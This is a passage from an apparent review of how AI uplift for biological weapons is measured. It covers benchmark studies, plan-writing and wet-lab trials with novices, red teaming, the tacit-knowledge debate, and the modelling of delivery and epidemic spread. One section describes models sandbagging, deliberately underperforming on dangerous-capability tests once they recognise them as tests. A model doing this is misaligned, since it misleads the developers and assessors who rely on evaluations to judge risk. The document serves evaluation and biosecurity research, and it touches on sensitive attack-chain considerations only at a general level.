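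The study's main figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a gain in accuracy. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. Even the low end would be a large improvement, so this result is much firmer than any from the 2024 studies.

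The result still comes from a small number of people. The ten participants without technical backgrounds each answered many questions, which improves the estimate of how those ten performed but is less useful for estimating how much novices vary. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they were novices in biology but not in AI. Someone new to both might have got less help.

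A more skilled user might also have got more from the models. On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone outscored the novices who were using models. In molecular biology, for example, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the novices' score. The novices must sometimes have ignored or overruled good advice, or failed to ask for it. They were also overconfident. When they used models and said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. This would matter a great deal in a real project, where a person has to know which of several confidently worded instructions to trust.

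The one benchmark without a gain involved a long virology task. Novices scored 58.2% without the models and 53.4% with them, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given both groups an important published paper, and they suspect this removed most of the searching a model would have helped with. That explanation is plausible, and it would mean that uplift depends heavily on the materials people already have.

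Almost 90% of the participants who used the models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards barely hinder misuse. That seems too strong, since participants who didn't complain about safeguards may not have defeated them, and a benchmark question may look more innocent than a request for help with an attack. The study also did not establish whether people could use the answers in a laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette (2026)*, which compares the study with Active Site's laboratory trial, concludes that the intellectual obstacles are falling faster than the physical ones.

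### Anthropic's plan-writing trials

Anthropic has repeated trials of this kind for several generations of its models. In the version for Claude 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic recruited eight to ten people per group through two contracting companies, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In July 2025 the institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study the year before.

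People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than those with only the internet and made far fewer critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to defeat the plan. Anthropic attributes the difference from RAND's null result to better models. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's participants worked in teams of mixed expertise, for weeks rather than days, and had to contend with safeguards. Anthropic's groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have shifted the average considerably.

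Later trials changed both the participants and the task. Anthropic ran a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 that was aimed at a higher danger level. Biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic ran a creative biology trial for Claude Opus 4.6. *RSP Evaluations* reports that average scores in the virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent, about two and a half times as high.

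These ratios can't be compared directly as a trend, because each depends on how well its comparison group did. If that group scores 0.27 and the maximum score is 1, the ratio can't exceed 3.7. If an easier task or stronger participants raised the comparison score to 0.5, the ratio couldn't exceed 2. A ratio of 2 can also represent a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.5 to 1, which would have very different implications. Ratios reported without a confidence interval or the number of participants are even harder to use, because the reader can't tell whether a change from one model to the next is larger than the variation between people.

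Comparisons between models within one trial are more informative. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Opus 4.6. This is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical failures would still fail. Scores of this kind rise with each part a person gets right, but an attack needs every stage to succeed. Someone could double their score and still have no real chance of success, and a later, smaller gain that removed the last critical failure could matter far more.

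Anthropic also had people plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, no participant produced a plan that the graders considered both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model. Mythos Preview tended to favour complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling which plans were feasible. These findings are useful because assessors can check whether later models have the same weaknesses.

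Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the company's upper danger level, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the upper level, with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, calls for larger trials with people and for independent assessment. Both would help. Small trials were adequate when models were obviously far from a threshold, but they are poorly suited to judging models near one.

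### Expert red teaming

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 combined its plan-writing trial with several sets of tasks that the model did alone and with expert red teaming, which is less structured. In red teaming, specialists probe a model across the whole process of developing a weapon and follow up whatever seems promising or worrying. They may therefore notice a new ability or a persistent kind of mistake that a fixed list of questions would miss. They can also recognise an answer that sounds convincing but would fail in practice, which novices often can't.

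The same expertise makes it hard to estimate uplift from the results. Specialists know what to ask and which answers to discard, so they may get more out of a model than a novice could. They may also undervalue an answer that they already knew but a less experienced person would find useful. There is normally no comparison group, and two specialists may judge the same model differently.

Alarming answers alone do not show that a model helps people plan an attack. RAND's teams obtained troubling material from the 2023 models, but Mouton and colleagues found that it generally mirrored what was already on the internet and did not improve the teams' plans. Expert judgement is still useful, because red teaming can reveal what a model might be able to do. A controlled trial can then test whether the model makes a difference to the people who use it.

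### Refusals, leaked questions and recognised tests

All three instruments can mislead if the model does not answer as it would for a determined attacker. The simplest problem is refusal. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on the long virology task, they scored refusals as zero, so a model that could answer but refused got the same score as one that couldn't. This is reasonable for measuring a product with its safeguards in place, but it understates the risk if somebody could remove them. Anyone with the necessary skill can try to do that with a model that its developer has released for download.

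Leaked questions, by contrast, can inflate scores. A few of Zhang's participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. If people can find a question online, it may also be in a model's training data, and the model may then reproduce an answer without being able to solve a similar problem. SecureBio keeps several of its benchmarks private, which reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions.

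Secrecy offers less protection against a model that recognises it is being tested. A list of numbered statements about virology looks like an exam, even to a model that has never seen those statements. Models can also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below their ability on tests of dangerous abilities. If a model did this, its benchmark score would be too low, and a plan-writing trial could be affected too, because the participants' requests might reveal that it was a test. The error would be largest, and matter most, for a capable model whose low score had persuaded its developer that further testing was unnecessary.

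## How is AI help in the laboratory measured?

People can know what to do in a laboratory and still be unable to do it, so the practical stages of the attack chain need separate tests. In a laboratory trial, volunteers attempt practical tasks with harmless materials. Some volunteers have an AI system, and others have only the internet. Such trials are slow and expensive, and few exist. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the largest one in the summer of 2025.

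### The Active Site trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with the kind of practical work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences, so many of these novices were biology students with very little practical experience.

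Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were told what to achieve, but had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but could not ask anyone for help. Before being assigned to groups, all participants were trained in laboratory safety and spent four hours learning to use language models. They received no other training.

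The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This avoided the refusals that had been a problem in RAND's red-team study. Most of the work relied on models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only a few days before.

The trial consisted of a warm-up task, three core tasks and an extra task in measurement. The researchers kept the tasks unconnected so that completing all five would not produce anything dangerous. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began and their detailed analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, so they could not choose whichever comparison looked most interesting. After the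 trial, they lowered the pass mark for the third core task to match what their own staff could achieve, but they still did not know who was in which group.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 people without it. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

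Success rates on the separate tasks come from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Core task 1 | 55% | 69% |
| Core task 2 | 18% | 16% |
| Core task 3 | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement task | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

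None of these differences was statistically significant. Core task 1 came closest (p = 0.059), and people with AI also finished it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap on this task was significant, at 80% against 63%. This result is weaker than it looks, because excluding people for what they did after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

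Since so few people finished everything, Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI group ahead on 16.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who completed the fifth step of a task had already completed the first four. A group that started better could therefore stay ahead at every later step without getting any more help. A statistical model that allowed for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. That is reasonable evidence of some help, especially with getting started.

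Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (It is a coincidence that the upper limit matches the one for the main result.)

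The combined model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, compared with 0.79 in the raw data. The estimate is higher because the model uses evidence from every task to adjust the estimate for each one. This is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the AI models may have been much less helpful with core task 2 than with core task 1.

### What the trial could have detected

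A trial's statistical power is the probability that it would produce a significant result if there were a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40% with AI. Far fewer people succeeded than they expected. With only 6.6% succeeding in the internet group, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean about 12% succeeding with AI, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

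The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices competent at this work within eight weeks. It does little to rule out a smaller benefit, because only nine people completed all three core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

Even so, the result surprised forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions from 77 forecasters who did not yet know the outcome. The median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. After seeing the result, the forecasters expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. They made this prediction without the later evidence about why the AI group had failed, and it may be too low.

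The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and some tasks were simpler than their real counterparts. Other conditions were harsher than in real life, because participants were limited to eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone a question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what leading models can do.

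### How people used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but the number varied widely, and some sent very few. Heavier users were no more likely to complete core task 1. Four in ten never sent a model a picture, although a photograph might have been the easiest way to ask what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

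Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access to AI models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues think the models, rather than the difficulty of the work, disappointed the first group.

One possible explanation is that benchmarks test models under conditions that novices can't reproduce. Experts write the questions in precise technical language. A novice may leave out the detail that matters, fail to ask the obvious next question or accept a wrong answer because it sounds right. Zhang and colleagues found similar overconfidence among novices on computer-based tasks. If this is the main reason, better training or a better interface could help people get more out of the same models.

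The other possibility is that the models' advice was bad. In core task 2, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues noted that models often gave wrong answers on this task, but the original counts did not show how many failures those answers could explain.

### The reanalysis

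Core task 2 required people to work out a design, which they could do on a computer, and then carry it out in practice. Models should be most useful for the design, which requires no manual skill. According to the original count, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to complete the task. It seemed that the other 44 had known what to do but failed in the practical work, as one would expect if hands-on skill were the main obstacle.

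SecureBio and RAND checked this against participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones. They recoded all 60 participants by what each had used in their last attempt. By this measure, 27 had chosen wrongly, including the four from the original count. Four more had chosen correctly but used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a design that could have worked.

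Twelve of the 56 people succeeded, or 21%. Of the 44 who had seemed to fail in the practical work, 27 could not have succeeded in their last attempt however skilful they were, because the design was wrong. Better advice, rather than more practice, could have helped them. Excluding them, the success rate is 12 out of 29, or 41%.

The 29 novices with correct designs are a selected group, so their 41% success rate might not apply to all novices if a model gave everyone a correct design. Those who could recognise good advice, or who checked it, may also have been more careful or persistent in the laboratory, so the people with faulty designs might have failed more often at the practical part even if their designs had been right. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine this afterwards, and say only that the success rate could be "as high as 41%".

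Using the last attempt may also raise the figure. People who succeeded had little reason to try again, so their last attempt would normally be the one that worked. Someone who failed in the practical part with a workable design and then switched to a faulty one would count as a design failure, which would make the practical part look easier than it was.

Of the 29 people with a workable design, 17 still failed to turn it into a finished result, though some may have run out of time. The reanalysis is convincing evidence that poor advice was a major cause of failure on this task, but much weaker evidence that the practical work was easy. The 41% success rate also doesn't measure uplift, because it covers only people who had AI.

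Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts, and performed much better on poorly written prompts. They think a new trial could find greater uplift. The second improvement may especially help novices, who often don't know how to phrase a technical question. With these models, more novices would probably reach the practical stage with a workable design, but only a new trial could show how many would then succeed.

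### Other laboratory studies

OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, began working together on the same problem a year before the Active Site trial. In 2024, Los Alamos announced a plan to measure how much GPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot standard laboratory tasks, but the study that followed tested novices.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience on a harmless three-day task. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one without it. After those who failed tried again, the totals were four with AI and three without. (The text mentions only one extra success in the internet-only group, which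 would make two, but the stated total and the results table both give three.) A final chemical check confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without.

One person more or less could have changed any of these comparisons, and Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the work as a pilot study too small for statistical conclusions. Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could have done alone. The laboratory's own publicity piece, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), was less cautious. It announced that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills, while Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with such an effect.

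The most useful findings came from watching people work. In early tests, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told participants to press a red button on equipment that had none, and they found the voice and video distracting. The o1 model seemed to avoid inventing buttons, but some participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed their work.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on how AI changes what people do and worry less about statistical significance. This approach suits a study of ten people and could help developers decide which kinds of answer to restrict. It is less helpful to a government that needs to know the size of the effect. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody could complete without AI, so that any uplift would stand out. But as the Active Site trial shows, when a task is so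 hard that few people in either group succeed, only a very large effect stands out.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run internal studies of novices in the laboratory but has published very little about the results. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, novices with a language model could complete difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not publish the number of participants or the success rate of people without a model, so outsiders can't tell how much the model helped. Heavier use may not have caused the success, since people who get further with a task have more to ask about. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success.

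AISI has firmer numbers for written work. It found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). It also tested some AI-written procedures in a laboratory and found that they could work. So a model can help a novice write usable instructions, but the Active Site results suggest that it helps novices much less when they have to carry out the work.

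Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a project that OpenAI ran with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 suggested improvements to laboratory procedures, trained scientists tried them out, and GPT-5 used their results to suggest more. Because the scientists already knew how to do the practical work, the project could show whether AI makes skilled scientists more effective, but it is not evidence about novices.

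### Why trials lag behind the models

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work. In a 2026 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such a trial. The trial's cost falls between those of two leading biology benchmarks, which were roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap.

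Laboratory trials are also too slow to run on every model before its release. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. One proposal is to run laboratory trials about twice a year and use them to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies run on each model. This would leave several months in which a model might be more dangerous than its developer thought. If a trial later revealed the danger, the company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but it could not recall one that people had already downloaded.

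Trials with experts would be harder still. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, new research has no agreed standard of success, and the work would need closer supervision because it could produce dangerous results. METR's post recommends that researchers start piloting such trials now.

The industry also has a stake in the results. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the Active Site trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board, and staff from several AI companies helped design and run the trial. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The blind judging and registered analysis protect the results from much of the potential bias, but they protect less against bias in the choice of tasks, which largely determines how much uplift a trial can detect.

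### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

These studies draw on an older argument about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from a mentor and that written instructions convey poorly. Scholars of biological weapons such as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson have stressed its importance. If they are right, even excellent instructions leave out much of what makes the work succeed. Experienced people make small judgements that they never write down and may not notice. Some of the skill also depends on a team having learned to work together, so an outsider can't acquire it by reading the team's papers or even by hiring one of its members.

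The failure of Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientifically trained members, fits this account, but one group can fail for many reasons. The cult also had no patient adviser available at any hour. Researchers now want to know whether a language model can supply enough of the missing knowledge.

In a 2025 paper, Brent and McKelvey criticised AI companies for assuming that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They pointed to people without formal training who had completed complex technical projects, and argued that much of what makes such work succeed can be put into words. Their examples show that some people can teach themselves difficult things, but not how often a self-taught person would succeed, because people who succeed attract more attention than people who give up.

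In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio article from October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak make a more careful version of the case. They think the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure correctly and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that these harder skills are a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to serious harm does not require them.

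To show how common the basic skills are, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition in engineering biology. These figures show that many people can learn laboratory work when they have teachers, colleagues and working equipment, but a sceptic could fairly reply that this is how people pass on tacit knowledge.

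The Active Site trial is a better test because its participants had no teacher, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the people with only the internet completed core task 1, which Hong and colleagues took as a challenge to the idea that the skills involved must come from a mentor. However, fewer than one in five completed core task 2 or core task 3. These results fit well with Jia and colleagues' view that some practical skills are much easier to learn than others. The trial did not test whether an attacker could manage with only the easier skills.

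Experts' sense of what is easy may also be unreliable, because people who have done something for years may well forget how hard it was at first. Jia and colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the median virologist expected 30% of the internet-only group to complete all three core tasks, more than four times the actual figure, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Only 17 virologists took part, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

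The two sides also tend to think of different kinds of knowledge. Jia and colleagues describe three kinds from earlier research: judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill, and knowledge shared across a group. A language model could plausibly help most with unwritten judgement, because a user can keep asking questions until they get the missing detail. Physical skill takes practice, and participants' preference for YouTube suggests that watching someone do a task is more useful than reading about it. Shared knowledge probably matters more to a team developing something new than to one person following an established procedure.

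Models that interpret photographs could help with problems that are hard to describe in words. AISI reports that in mid-2025 models first outperformed experts at troubleshooting from images. In the Active Site trial, however, people who sent models more images were no more likely to complete core task 1. They may have needed better models, or practice in using them with images.

Automation could make the dispute less important without settling it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and control the instruments that run them. The person making the request needs less practical skill because the system relies on the skill of the people who built and maintain it. Staff still prepared the materials and dealt with some equipment failures, and Turner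 notes that the study did not show that novices could use the system for dangerous work. If laboratories like this become common, a novice's lack of skill will offer less protection against misuse, and safety will depend more on whether owners check who is using their laboratories and for what.

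## How are delivery and spread modelled?

Someone who had made a dangerous agent would still have to avoid discovery, release it and, if the aim was an epidemic, infect people who then infected others. Public assessments don't simulate these steps in detail. They represent them with a few broad probabilities, because there is very little data and because a detailed simulation could help an attacker. In Righetti's GovAI model, three of the six parameters cover what lies between success in the laboratory and a death toll:

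| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational success | Chance that someone able to do the laboratory work also overcomes the practical obstacles outside it | 65% for people with relevant PhDs, 26% for others | 40–100% and 10–70% |
| Escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | 20% | 10–40% |
| Deaths | Average number of deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 0.1–10 million |

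### Harm with and without transmission

If an agent does not spread from person to person, the number of deaths is the number of people exposed, times the share of them who fall ill, times the share of the ill who die. Doubling the deaths would require exposing roughly twice as many people, so the size of the attack limits the harm.

With a transmissible agent, the main uncertainty is whether the outbreak sustains itself. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays below 1, each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last and the outbreak ends. One initial case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and five if R is 0.8. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, changes in behaviour or public health measures bring it down, although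 it may still die out by chance while it is small. A modest difference in R can therefore determine whether an outbreak ends after a handful of cases or becomes an epidemic, so it makes sense to estimate the probability of escalation separately.

This is largely why Righetti concentrates on epidemics. Tin and colleagues, cited in the GovAI report, count nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Non-transmissible agents would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if more than ten attacks a year each killed over 100 people, and defences would probably improve after the first few.

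Righetti acknowledges one exception, a large-scale attack with a non-transmissible agent, which the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 could kill as many people as some pandemics. Righetti thinks such an attack would probably require at least a moderately resourced group, so a model of lone attackers can reasonably leave it out.

### One rate for the practical obstacles

Volunteers in laboratory trials are given a working laboratory and don't have to avoid detection. The operational success rate accounts for the obstacles these trials leave out. It combines obtaining hazardous material, setting up a laboratory, avoiding detection and releasing the agent in one number, so it provides no separate estimate for release. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed about how difficult release would be, and the report omits the details as too sensitive.

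With no direct data, Righetti used comparisons. An engineering method for predicting human error gives a failure rate of about 30% for unfamiliar, complex tasks. At that rate, someone would complete four such tasks about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in 10 of 48 cases, or 21%. Righetti took a lower bound of 6% from plots to assassinate US presidents and an upper bound of 78% from a study of 23 elaborate heists.

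Two of these figures are close, but neither measures delivery. The weapons database counts people who obtained an agent, whether or not they could have used it, and the engineering calculation assumes four independent, equally hard tasks. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the true rate is near 20% or 25%.

Righetti then adjusted the rate upwards, because people who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable or determined than average. The report's text gives the adjusted rate for people without a relevant PhD as 50%, but its table of estimates gives 26%. The summary tables also describe the rate as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", which is the opposite of how the model uses it.

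Some of the report's reviewers were unconvinced that this parameter was useful. One noted that the person handling the science "may be terrible at operational security issues", in which case success in the laboratory would be a poor predictor of success outside it. Another thought the two were too closely linked to estimate separately.

The rate also stays the same in Righetti's main AI scenario, even though the AI helps people write satisfactory attack plans. Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out: AI would help with practical obstacles, but the people who needed AI to succeed in the laboratory would be less exceptional than those who can succeed today. This is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect. If AI's practical help were the larger effect, the model would understate the increase in risk.

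### From release to epidemic

Righetti bases the 20% escalation estimate on three judgements: a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies one that could, and an 80% chance that it then does. These multiply to 16%, which Righetti rounds to 20%.

The experts disagreed most about whether a suitable design exists. In a survey accompanying the report, the answers formed two clusters, one around likely and the other around unlikely. An estimate of 20% falls between the clusters and may not represent what many people in either believe. The interval of 10% to 40% also gives little weight to the view that the chance is close to zero.

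The question's wording may explain part of the split. Some people who answered above 95% cited COVID-19 as proof, although the strains behind past pandemics would not necessarily cause a new one today. Others seemed unsure whether to allow for public health measures. Righetti therefore gave the survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. Some decision-makers can ask for more detail, but outside readers can't check the basis for one of the model's most important numbers.

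Accidents provide a little evidence. A pandemic in 1977 may have begun with a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial, which would show that human error can start a pandemic. But one of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that accidental releases have usually spread very little. Accidents are also an imperfect comparison with attacks, because the people responsible for an accident usually want to contain it.

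The model uses the same escalation rate for all attackers, but the reviewers' median estimates of this rate varied with the attacker's training. If AI mainly increases the number of less-trained people who can complete the laboratory work, and their releases would be less likely to cause an epidemic, using a single rate overstates the risk AI adds.

### Natural pandemics as a guide to deaths

No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so Righetti uses natural epidemics to estimate how many people one would kill. Marani and colleagues studied epidemics since 1600, and their data imply an average of about 2.2 million deaths for each year an epidemic lasts. Glennerster and colleagues used only modern data, removed the most extreme possibilities and got 1.5 million a year. Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, which doubles both figures. A third study, of twentieth-century influenza pandemics,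 gives about 20 million deaths per pandemic.

The average depends heavily on the rarest events. Without the influenza study, most of the estimates Righetti compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people as well lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

An invented example in Righetti's instructions to reviewers shows why. An event has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The expected toll is 1.045 million deaths, and all but 45,000 of those come from the least likely outcome. (The instructions give the total as 1.4 million, which is an arithmetical error.)

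Righetti's final estimate of 2.5 million deaths comes from a range that stops at 10 million, although the report puts excess deaths from COVID-19 at about 20 million. Its appendix puts the average epidemic at about 300,000 deaths, roughly an eighth of the estimate used in the model. Reasonable choices about how to use the same historical record can therefore change the expected harm several-fold.

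*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm from cyberattacks will exceed a certain amount. This probability would also be useful for epidemics, since an average of 2.5 million could describe either a fairly predictable event or a small chance of an enormous one.

Data on natural pandemics could understate the harm from an attack, because an attacker would be trying to cause harm and so might be less likely to produce the mildest outcomes. But an attacker might also settle for whatever was easiest to make. Forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data suggest. Righetti suggests this is because causing one deliberately may be much harder than the natural record implies.

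The public health response adds uncertainty in both directions. Many of the epidemics since 1600 happened before modern medicine, so the same diseases might kill fewer people now. One reviewer thought a vaccine could arrive even faster than before if scientists knew the agent's genetic sequence from the start. But manufacturers would still have to produce enough of it, people would have to accept it, and modern travel could spread the disease in the meantime. Recent death tolls also come from societies whose basic services mostly kept running, so they are a poor guide to a pandemic severe enough to stop those services.

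Assessors also have to avoid counting the response twice. Quarantine can prevent a release from becoming an epidemic, which lowers the escalation rate, and it can reduce deaths in an epidemic that has already begun. Historical death tolls already reflect whatever measures people took at the time.

### Too few cases to check the estimates

One historical survey that Righetti cites found only 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired the weapons. The cases involved different people, agents and aims, so they provide very little data on any one threat. Such records also tend to miss people who tried and gave up, which makes success look more common than it was.

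If no terrorist has ever released an agent capable of causing an epidemic, there are no past cases from which to estimate the escalation rate. The absence of such epidemics is then as compatible with a rate of 1% as with one of 50%. The historical record is reassuring about how rarely people have tried and succeeded, but it provides very little evidence about what would follow if someone did.

### The stage that AI evaluations miss

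In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues assessed seven kinds of test as possible indicators of biological risk and found none specific to delivery. Most covered planning, changes to an agent or laboratory troubleshooting. They list Anthropic's uplift trials in a table as covering the chain as far as delivery, but describe the same trials in the text as "lab-only".

A few studies have assessed delivery through written answers and plans. One of the five tasks in OpenAI's 2024 study concerned release, and RAND's specialists scored the operational side of each attack plan. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) describes Ackerman and colleagues' framework for writing benchmarks, which accounts for attackers' abilities and operational requirements. Such work can show whether AI improves an answer or a plan, but not how likely anyone is to carry out delivery successfully.

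This makes it harder to rely on later stages as a barrier. Harvard's Belfer Center, for example, says that laboratories, trained personnel and specialised equipment "are still barriers to misuse". Laboratory trials provide some support for that claim, but no equivalent evidence exists for delivery. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the reassurance about delivery comes from an assumption about the attack chain, not a measurement.

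The lack of tests is not evidence that AI helps with delivery. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the evaluations of eight AI companies and found that they largely missed the physical obstacles that sceptics consider most important. It concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that the risk was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions. The same caution seems appropriate for delivery.

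The gap could also undermine safety thresholds. Anterola and colleagues suggest basing a future threshold on how much AI helps with the stages that most hold attackers back, and they count delivery among these. If nobody measures how much AI helps with delivery, an increase in that help can't trigger the threshold.

Filling this gap in public would be hazardous. Examiners would need a marking scheme that separates delivery methods that would work from those that would not, and that scheme would be valuable to an attacker. Published scores could also show them which AI system to ask. Laboratory studies can use harmless, unconnected tasks, but an exercise realistic enough to measure delivery might teach participants the dangerous part. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, calls for tests that together cover a whole pathway to harm while minimising hazardous information, but these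 aims conflict at the delivery stage.

A government could test delivery in secret and publish only a general result, but readers would need enough detail to interpret it. For example, Ho and Berg found that Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores in its weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4.

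## How is a trial result turned into a yearly risk?

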